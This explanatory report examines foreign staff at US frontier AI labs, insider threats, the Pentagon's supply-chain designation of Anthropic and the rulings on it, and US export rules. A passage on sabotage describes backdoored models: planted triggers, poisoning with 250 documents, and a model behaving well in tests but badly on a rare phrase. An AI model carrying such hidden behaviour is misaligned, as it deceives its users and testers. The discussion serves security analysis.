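# Foreign staff in AI development: trust, security and the effects on speed and safety

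## Foreign staff in AI laboratories and the ways staff can endanger a system

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, recruit researchers from all over the world. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, but a large share of the people who design and train their models grew up in other countries. Many are foreign nationals, meaning people who are not US citizens, including both temporary visa holders and long-term permanent residents. This raises the question of whether their presence makes the systems they build less trustworthy. The question is fairly new for AI companies, but arms makers have dealt with a version of it for decades under the name of insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access will steal, leak or sabotage.

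On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could access its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which also cites a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, until industry objected. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon named Anthropic's foreign staff as a security risk. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, Casiano's *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security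 alarms, advocates warn* (2026) reported advocacy groups' complaints about a lack of federal oversight. By November OpenAI was reportedly hiring from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

The US government has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has made recruiting them a national priority, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026). Not everyone who worries about espionage welcomes the US restrictions. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn warned at length about theft from American labs but also urged the United States to admit more talented foreigners and make them feel welcome.

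### Who builds frontier AI

The number of foreign nationals working at each AI lab is not public, as Just Security notes, so every figure in circulation is a proxy.

The most quoted figure is that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET drew up three lists of the top hundred authors at US institutions between 2010 and 2021, ranked by number of AI papers, by citations and by h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). The lists overlap and together include 217 people, at least 152 of whom were born abroad, went to high school abroad or took a degree abroad. China was the probable country of origin of 50, India of 14 and the United Kingdom of 10.

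Because of that "or", the foreign group includes both an Ohioan with an Oxford doctorate and someone who came from Shanghai aged three and has carried a US passport ever since. CSET made no claim about anyone's legal status. It looked mostly at senior academics. About 74 percent held their main post at a university when they published the work, and most had reached late career or retired by 2022. The list of most-cited authors is closer to the labs, since 61 of its hundred worked in industry, and 69 percent of the full list were foreign-born or foreign-educated. So the figure probably applies tolerably well to companies, at least for the generation before ChatGPT.

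A second set of figures is based on where researchers took their first degree. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute, sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), 47 percent of the 2022 sample worldwide had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among those working at US institutions, 38 percent had a Chinese first degree and 37 percent an American one, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), puts the corresponding 2019 shares at 27 and 31 percent.

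The Economist has since extended the count to 2025. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of that year's authors started out in China, and nearly 70 percent of the researchers with a Chinese first degree had stayed there. The worldwide share is therefore a poor guide to who works in San Francisco's AI laboratories.

Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree "a rough proxy" for origin, and it can misclassify people. One member of the team behind OpenAI's video model Sora was born and raised in China, finished high school in Nanjing and then studied at Berkeley. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* points out that MacroPolo's method would count that person as American.

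Only partial information is available about foreign staff at frontier labs themselves. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven researchers who were joining. All eleven were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a memo that Metz and Tan describe in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. These details again cover birthplace and education rather than current citizenship, and some of the eleven may well be US citizens by now. Meta also won approval that year for about 6,300 H-1B visas, which are temporary permits for skilled foreign workers. Only Amazon won more. This figure measures legal status, but it covers the whole company, including advertising engineers, and leaves out every foreign national with permanent residence.

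Taken together, these figures imply that roughly six or seven in ten established AI researchers at US institutions were born or educated abroad, with people from China the largest foreign group. The number who are foreign nationals today is unknown.

### Nationality, legal status, workplace and employer

Arguments about foreign staff tend to conflate several facts about a person that can each involve a different country. For example, an engineer called Mei could be a citizen of China and a permanent resident of the United States. Her employer could have its headquarters in France and have posted her to its London office for a year.

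Four governments now have some power over the situation, each for a different reason. Mei's nationality gives China a legal claim on Mei personally. Mei's status matters under United States export law, which restricts what companies may release to a "foreign person". That category is narrower than "foreign national" because it excludes permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees. On a visit to California, Mei could read controlled source code without anyone needing an export licence. If a colleague there e-mailed the same code to London, that would be an export because the code would leave the country. Because the workplace is in Britain, British police and courts have power over Mei's laptop and the office's servers. The French government can give orders to the company itself.

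Citizenship, location, employer and family ties each affect the danger differently. If the company moves Mei to Shanghai, Mei's passport stays the same, but Chinese officers can now enter the office. If a Chinese firm buys the company, every American employee works for an employer that Beijing can command. Mei could become a US citizen and still have parents in Chengdu.

The published counts also blur these facts. In an earlier study of conference authors, MacroPolo (2019) classed a Microsoft researcher in Beijing as working at an American institution, which is correct about the employer but misleading about where the researcher works.

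### Theft of weights and methods

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run or alter the model. To steal them, an employee needs permission to read the storage that holds them or control of the machines that run the model, and few people have either. Just Security puts those who could move raw weights in the smallest and most sensitive group of lab staff, along with those who could disable a model's safeguards.

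Methods are harder to secure because the recipe for training a good model is spread across a research team's code, notes and memories, and anyone who resigns takes part of it with them. Lohn compares this with the machines that print advanced chips, where stolen blueprints are of limited use without engineers who have decades of experience keeping the machines running. Companies are now writing down more of their staff's know-how so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it easier to copy.

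The motive for theft has grown too. According to Lohn, China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. Now the best models help find weaknesses in software, and a rival government cannot sign up to try a model that its developer has withheld from release.

 

A researcher's nationality plausibly affects the risk of espionage. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, ranks insiders as the most damaging channel of Chinese espionage. It says that state programmes such as Thousand Talents have led engineers inside US firms to pass on trade secrets. A researcher from China is an easier target for such a programme than one from the United States, because they speak the language, have contacts in China and may want to return.

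Theft often does not require a foreign employee. Foreign intelligence officers now pose as online consultancies, offer people in the United States harmless paid work such as a research paper, and then ask for more, according to an FBI official's remarks in Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*. This approach also works on citizens. Some theft involves no employee at all. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of extracting the capabilities of American models from outside on an industrial scale, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Metz and Tan write that fears of Chinese nationals stealing secrets "are not unfounded" and cite a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system, but a hacker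 carried it out, so it is weak evidence about employees.

Finding out whether foreign staff steal more often than citizens would require the number of thefts by each group and the size of each group. The labs do not publish the group sizes, and any count of thefts leaves out those that were never detected.

### Sabotage and hidden behaviour

An employee could also damage a model, or train it to do something that its owners and users do not know about. For example, a model might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a certain organisation. A saboteur has to be able to change the training data, the training code or the tests, but does not need to steal the weights. Security measures that protect only the weights would therefore overlook some potential saboteurs, such as the contractors who write training examples.

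The change to the training data can be small. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model. An outsider could try to put that many on public web pages and wait for a developer to collect them.

A citizen with a grudge has the same opportunities to tamper with a model as a foreign agent, and so does an executive who wants the model to favour the company. The case for suspecting foreign staff in particular is about motive. A thief can profit directly, by starting a company or taking a better job, whereas a saboteur usually gains little unless somebody else is directing the work. The case therefore depends on a government being able to recruit or pressure an employee.

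### Pressure through family or home-country law

A government that pressures an employee can use whatever access that employee already has. An employee who can read model weights could be made to steal them, and one who can edit training data could be made to sabotage the model. An employee with neither kind of access can still describe the office, the security routine and which colleagues are short of money.

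Lohn says that China has both tempted and coerced AI researchers to go there. The example of coercion is Operation Fox Hunt, Beijing's campaign to bring back people it wants from abroad. Lohn gives this one line in the testimony and names no researcher. The claim is also about getting people to move to China, which is different from forcing them to spy inside an American lab.

Nationality arguably matters more for coercion by a foreign government than for any other way staff could do harm, but even here it is a rough guide. A government can put pressure on people when their relatives, property or future travel are within its reach. A naturalised American with a brother in Wuhan may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated, yet a check that looks only at citizenship would flag only the Chinese citizen.

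### China's National Intelligence Law

The legal part of the argument usually rests on a statute that China adopted in June 2017, which the Pentagon relied on in its case against Anthropic's staff. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for the help the agencies need, and Article 10 lets the agencies operate in China and abroad. People who obstruct intelligence work risk up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals.

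Article 7 has no exception for citizens who live overseas. Specialists disagree about how far its obligations reach. Murray Scot Tanner, writing in Lawfare in 2017, soon after the law took effect, called the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and thought they especially affected the Chinese partners and colleagues of foreigners. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun read the law much more narrowly in a declaration that Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, submitted to US regulators in 2018. They argued that it did not empower the state to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment and did not apply to the company's subsidiaries abroad.

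Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, answered in 2019 that this kind of close reading misses the point, because a company that refused a demand would have no independent court to protect it. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has since argued that foreign commentators greatly exaggerate the importance of Article 7. The two disagree less than they seem to, because if the Chinese state can pressure people whatever the statute says, the statute is weak evidence of how much it does so.

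Clarke's point about power seems more useful in the case of an engineer in San Francisco. Chinese police cannot lawfully detain anyone there, but they can visit the engineer's parents or wait for the engineer to fly home, as they could before 2017. China does not recognise dual nationality, so Article 7 no longer applies to an engineer who becomes an American citizen, but the police can still reach the engineer's parents in China. On paper, the law requires a Chinese citizen who receives such a demand to help, but it is not evidence that any particular person has received one.

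### A slant from the developer's own state

There is no serious doubt that the law reaches organisations inside China, where the state also has more direct tools. Lohn writes that China's leaders know a model can carry its designers' view of the world and therefore place requirements on Chinese AI developers. The state can tell a company to make its model avoid a subject or favour a position.

Staff introduce a slant of this kind through their ordinary work, on instructions from management, so it requires no rogue employee or secret access. Their nationality matters little. An American engineer at a lab in Hangzhou would train the model under the same rules as everyone else there, and those rules would not apply to a Chinese engineer at a lab in San Francisco. The important factor is which government has power over the employer. The US government has that power over American labs and used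 it in its June order to Anthropic.

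## The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic's foreign staff made it a security risk

The Pentagon raised the nationality of Anthropic's staff during a lawsuit over Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The contract terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets on its own. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order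 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### Two designations under two statutes

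A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no statutory basis. Hegseth made the designations formal on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of them the next day.

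He used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage the Pentagon's national security systems, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into them or otherwise subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing and is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may do such things to a product, extract data from it or otherwise "manipulate" it, in order to spy on its users or stop it working properly. Challenges under § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Judge Rita Lin in the federal district court for Northern California.

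An engineer who planted code in Claude on the Chinese government's orders would plausibly meet both definitions. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger § 3252 addresses as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic, the one about foreign staff came closest to what worried Congress when it passed the older law.

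### Emil Michael's declaration

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote its risk assessment of the company. On 17 March, in a sworn declaration opposing Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction, Michael said Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China. He argued that this increased the security risk because China's National Intelligence Law could oblige Chinese citizens to help the country's intelligence agencies. Michael accepted that other American labs also had foreign staff, but said their leaders' assurances and past conduct offset the risk.

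His argument has five premises:

1. Anthropic employs many foreign nationals, including many from China, to build its models.
2. The Chinese government can require or pressure some of them to help it.
3. Those employees could sabotage the Pentagon's systems or give away something valuable about them.
4. Other labs have the same problem, but their leaders can be trusted to contain it.
5. Anthropic's leaders cannot.

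The conclusion is that Anthropic is a greater risk than its competitors.

Michael is probably right that Anthropic employs many people from other countries, since most established AI researchers at US institutions were born or educated abroad. No public data show whether Anthropic employs more foreign staff than OpenAI or Google. The phrase "from China" is also ambiguous, since it could include naturalised Americans, who are no longer subject to China's National Intelligence Law.

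Beijing could also plausibly put pressure on some of these employees, which is a reason for any lab to take precautions but poor evidence that anything has happened at Anthropic. In March the Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic technology already on its systems for malicious or unintended intrusions. By August, as Lin noted, government lawyers were not claiming that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

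### What an employee could do to the Pentagon's Claude

A disloyal employee at Anthropic would have trouble reaching a model that the military already runs. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, once it hands a Claude Gov model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type into it. The model does not change by itself, and to change its behaviour Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it for use. Anthropic's only role in the testing is to answer feedback.

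A saboteur would therefore have to tamper with the next version during training and go undetected in those tests. This could happen, because testers use prompts that resemble the military's real tasks, and a model could behave well on all of them but badly in response to a rare phrase that nobody tried. But Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate.

Testing does not prevent theft. A foreign intelligence agency with a stolen copy of the weights could study it at leisure for weaknesses, some of which might also exist in the version the Pentagon uses. So premise 3 is right about what could happen, and it applies equally to any lab whose models the military uses.

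### How much of the argument depends on nationality

Michael's concession about other labs greatly reduces the role of nationality. Suppose two labs each start with ten units of risk from foreign staff. Good management removes 80 percent of it at one lab and poor management removes 20 percent at the other, leaving two units and eight. The second lab is then four times as risky as the first. If both labs halved their foreign staff, the figures would fall to one and four, but the ratio would stay the same.

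Hiring foreign staff makes good management more important, but it doesn't show which company is managed worse. Unless Anthropic had more foreign staff than its competitors, or gave them more access, the case for treating it differently rested entirely on the claim that its leaders were less trustworthy.

One version of the Pentagon's claim is reasonable. Officials cannot monitor a private lab day to day, so they depend on its managers to screen new staff, limit who can access the model weights and report breaches even when doing so is embarrassing. If officials think the managers are dishonest, they have good reason to worry more about all the staff, including those a foreign government might pressure.

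Michael's reasons for distrusting Anthropic seem like weak evidence that its managers would overlook a spy or hide a theft. In a four-page memo of 2 March, he traced the rising risk to Anthropic's insistence on its contract terms, its alleged demand for a say in military operations, its statements to the press, and its leadership's questions about the use of Claude during an operation. None of these involved careless security. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

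Other labs' assurances would need examining too. A chief executive's promise to permit all lawful uses of a model does not stop an engineer from copying it. Access limits, logs and background checks might prevent that, and a lab can have strong or weak safeguards whatever its views on autonomous weapons.

The limited evidence about Anthropic's own security mostly weighed against the Pentagon's claim. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. That is a serious check, but it concerns the company's fitness to handle classified work and does not mean that the agency investigated every researcher who trains Claude. In reply to Michael's claim, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said that Anthropic was regarded as strict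 about insider threats. Reputation is weaker evidence than an audit, and Hammond's institute filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Still, the clearance and the reputation both bear on security, unlike the dispute over contract terms.

### A reason given after the decision

Michael signed the declaration two weeks after the formal designations and eight days after Anthropic sued. Government lawyers later added it to the official record as a "fuller explanation" of the Pentagon's thinking at the time. The record of the decision itself was thin. Besides Michael's memo, it contained a contractor's preliminary due diligence report dated 26 February. In Lin's view, that report provided no evidence of the risks that supposedly led to the designation. The Pentagon had identified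 no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March.

The Pentagon's concern about foreign staff could still have been real even though it was raised late, but officials did not act as though Anthropic's staff were the problem. Hegseth's ultimatum was about contract wording. His alternative, the Defense Production Act, would have forced the company to supply models made by the same employees. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, which would have left every foreign researcher in place, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

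In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports the National Security Agency was already using it. If the government had believed that Chinese staff made Anthropic's products unacceptably dangerous, it would presumably have wanted to know who built Mythos before using it.

In a later filing, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance whatever the contract said, so signing it would not have removed the danger. This argument fits a worry about insiders better than Hegseth's ultimatum does. But the filing described Anthropic imposing its own "moral and policy judgments", which is a fear about the company's leaders, not about employees who answer to Beijing.

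Michael also changed his other claims. In his 17 March declaration, he called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin cited the 17 March declaration on several points, including the predicted shutdown and an internal memo by Amodei that had leaked to the press. Her 59-page order did not discuss the nationality of Anthropic's staff, so she neither accepted nor rejected Michael's claim about them.

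She identified "trust" as what remained of the government's case after it gave up the idea that Anthropic could reach into deployed models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so trust was the only factor unique to Anthropic. Michael's own concession about other labs supports the same conclusion.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts by adversaries, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on certain contract terms. She also found that the officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. Among other evidence, she cited posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics and "arrogance", and passages in Michael's memo where he gave its public statements as grounds for distrust. The government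 had also given Anthropic no chance to respond first, and had not shown that it considered any milder measure.

One of her procedural findings is relevant to the staffing claim, although she did not make the connection. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence before a designation under § 3252, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. Counterintelligence specialists are the right people to judge whether foreign agents might exploit a lab's employees, and the Pentagon's own specialists had cleared Anthropic.

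The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government, disagreed with the ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This serious objection would be just as strong if Anthropic employed only Americans.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

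A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave these grounds: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

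Foreign staff are not among these grounds, and the majority's stated reasons would support the same result if everyone at Anthropic were an American citizen. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a longer account that covers the Pentagon's stated reasons, the majority's legal reasoning and the dissent, does not mention foreign staff either. The same three judges had refused to suspend the designation in April, when they wrote that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms had prompted it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

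Katsas read the statute broadly, finding a supply-chain risk wherever any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever their motive. Katsas did not question Anthropic's "noble intentions", as Bot Mutiny reports, but held that only the company's conduct counted under the definition. Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever.

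At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao both emphasized how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so this, like the nationality of staff, gives the Pentagon a reason to be careful with all its AI suppliers, not just Anthropic.

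Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. That would exclude a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on how customers use its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and risking designation as a threat. On Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would have needed evidence of something covert. The claim about foreign staff could have supplied that evidence if there had been facts about a particular employee or weakness in Anthropic's security.

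### Why the courts reached opposite results

The two courts differed mostly because they were applying different statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert military systems, while the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether any person might manipulate a product for any reason. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

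The courts disagree more directly on free speech. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin considered and rejected that explanation, noting that the same limits had been in force while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic its clearance, and that talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the argument became public. Her case covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors as well as the designation. Those two measures reached far beyond military systems, which made them harder to explain as security precautions.

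They also read the technical facts differently. Lin stressed that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so a future version presented no emergency. Katsas treated the need for new versions as the source of the risk. He also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic without studying every possible use of Claude by every contractor. He held that the need to move quickly excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response, and refused on 3 June to change its decision.

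CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, called the ruling troubling because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Officials who want to exclude a lab no longer have to prove bad intent, so a claim about its foreign staff might succeed on less evidence. But they may not need to mention foreign staff at all if the lab's openly stated restrictions are enough to justify excluding it.

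### Where the litigation stands

The § 4713 designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The company argued in its request that the panel's decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

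Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The Pentagon may still choose another supplier by lawful means. The government had already appealed the preliminary injunction that Lin granted in March. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that this appeal has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit since April and that her final judgment has probably superseded it. The government had 60 days, until 26 October, to file a new appeal against that judgment.

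## How US export law treats foreign research staff

Under US export law, whether an employee may see a particular technology depends on the technology, the person's legal status and sometimes the last country where the person settled. The Pentagon's complaint instead treated Anthropic's foreign staff as a single group.

Two sets of rules matter for research staff. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and know-how with civilian uses, including those that also have military uses. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

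### The deemed-export rule

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justifies this on the grounds that there is no more effective way to pass on design know-how than to work alongside someone in a laboratory or on a production floor.

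"Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as the recipe for etching a chip. Source code counts too, but object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, does not. A foreign engineer in California can therefore run a controlled program without a licence but may need one to read its source code.

The EAR apply to nearly all unpublished technology in the United States, but they require a licence for only a small part of it. BIS lists the items it restricts in the Commerce Control List, which includes technology for designing certain chips and for developing some kinds of software that break into computers. Anything that is subject to the rules but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and companies can send it to most countries freely. An engineer who designs an AI lab's own chips could handle listed technology in the first week, while one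 who tunes a chatbot's tone could probably spend a whole career there without doing so.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns it in conversation or in writing. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, using a password to open controlled files counts as a release to whoever then reads them, but having access to files that are still properly encrypted does not.

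These definitions fit AI models awkwardly. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download it and get no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But frontier models can probably write out controlled technical information on request, according to an earlier Just Security analysis. A foreign researcher who tests an unreleased model with questions about weapons might therefore receive controlled technology in its replies. As an essay for the Harvard Law Review points out, it is unsettled whether every reply from a model is an export. The June order against two Anthropic models has made the question more pressing.

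### Whose country counts

Refugees and people who have been granted asylum are exempt from the rule, like permanent residents, because the law counts them as "protected individuals". People still waiting for an asylum decision are not exempt.

BIS classifies a foreign person by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In one of its examples, an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain comes to work in the United States, and BIS treats a release to them as an export to Britain. By the same logic, a release to a Chinese citizen with permanent residency in Britain would count as an export to Britain, even though that person still holds a Chinese passport and remains subject to China's National Intelligence Law.

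So the test is a poor measure of how much pressure Beijing could put on someone. A person's family, professional, financial and employment ties are a better measure, but BIS looks at them only when the person's status is unclear, for instance because of possible links to a missile programme.

The rule also applies outside the United States. If someone at a US lab's London office shows controlled American source code to a Chinese citizen with no British residency, that is a "deemed reexport" to China. There are exceptions for some staff of foreign companies that already have permission to receive the code.

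### When the employer needs a licence

The employer needs a licence to release technology to a foreign employee if it would need one to send the same technology to the country that counts as the employee's. Licence exceptions can remove this requirement. Some cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China, as Just Security notes.

A person's other employer can matter more than their citizenship. BIS gives the example of an Indian researcher on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions. An American firm would need a licence to share technology with the researcher, even if it could normally send that technology to India without one, because BIS treats a release to the researcher as a release to the organisation. If the researcher had left that job for good, only the ordinary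 rules for India would apply.

Each licence application covers one person. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the employer sends copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit, and a résumé that covers education, jobs, publications and any military service. The employer must explain any gaps in the résumé. It also describes how the person will use the technology and attaches its technology control plan, the written rules on who may access controlled technology.

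BIS's stated policy is to approve a licence application if the employer accepts the conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will be diverted to unauthorised uses or users. The conditions usually include an annual report on the employee's immigration and job status. The employee must also promise in writing not to pass the technology on without permission. The reporting ends if the employee becomes a permanent resident (green card holder), because a licence is no longer needed. While an application is pending, the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work, and this delay can matter a great deal in a field where a new model comes out every few weeks.

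BIS says that the EAR do not regulate employment. A lab may employ a Chinese citizen who has permission to work in the United States without asking BIS, but it may need a licence to share controlled technology with that employee.

BIS has also left foreign staff out of some of its newer controls. In early 2025 the licence requirement for sending certain chip-making equipment, and the related software and technology, to China excluded deemed exports. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a September 2024 rule on advanced technologies, including quantum computing, excluded some deemed exports and gave a general licence for others, with annual reports, to avoid disrupting research. A company could therefore be barred from sending a document to Shanghai but allowed to show it to a Chinese engineer in Oregon. This makes sense if the value of the engineer's work in America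 outweighs the risk that they will take the knowledge home.

### Published research and open weights

Technology that anyone can get without restriction is outside the EAR. Posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. Researchers may also send an unpublished paper to foreign co-authors or reviewers if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

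A related exemption covers fundamental research, meaning science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Most university work on AI probably qualifies, but much of a frontier lab's work does not, because a result becomes subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep it private. The exemption also does not cover controlled technology needed for the research. For example, a doctoral student may be free to publish a new way of testing chips but still need a licence to see the confidential design of the chip being tested.

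Open weights, which a developer posts for anyone to download, count as published and so fall outside the rules. A company might therefore need a licence to show a file to one foreign employee but not to release it to everyone. The rules exempt published technology because a licence can hardly protect something that everyone already has, but this makes the exemption depend on whether the company publishes the technology, not on how dangerous it is.

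### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, as part of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a worldwide system of licences for advanced chips and AI models. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting the main training run and any later training. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. BIS chose computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

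The threshold could rise over time. The entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model with published weights, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow*. If somebody published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence.

Companies would have needed a licence to export covered weights to any country. BIS would have presumptively approved exports to 17 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and to companies headquartered there, and presumptively refused all others.

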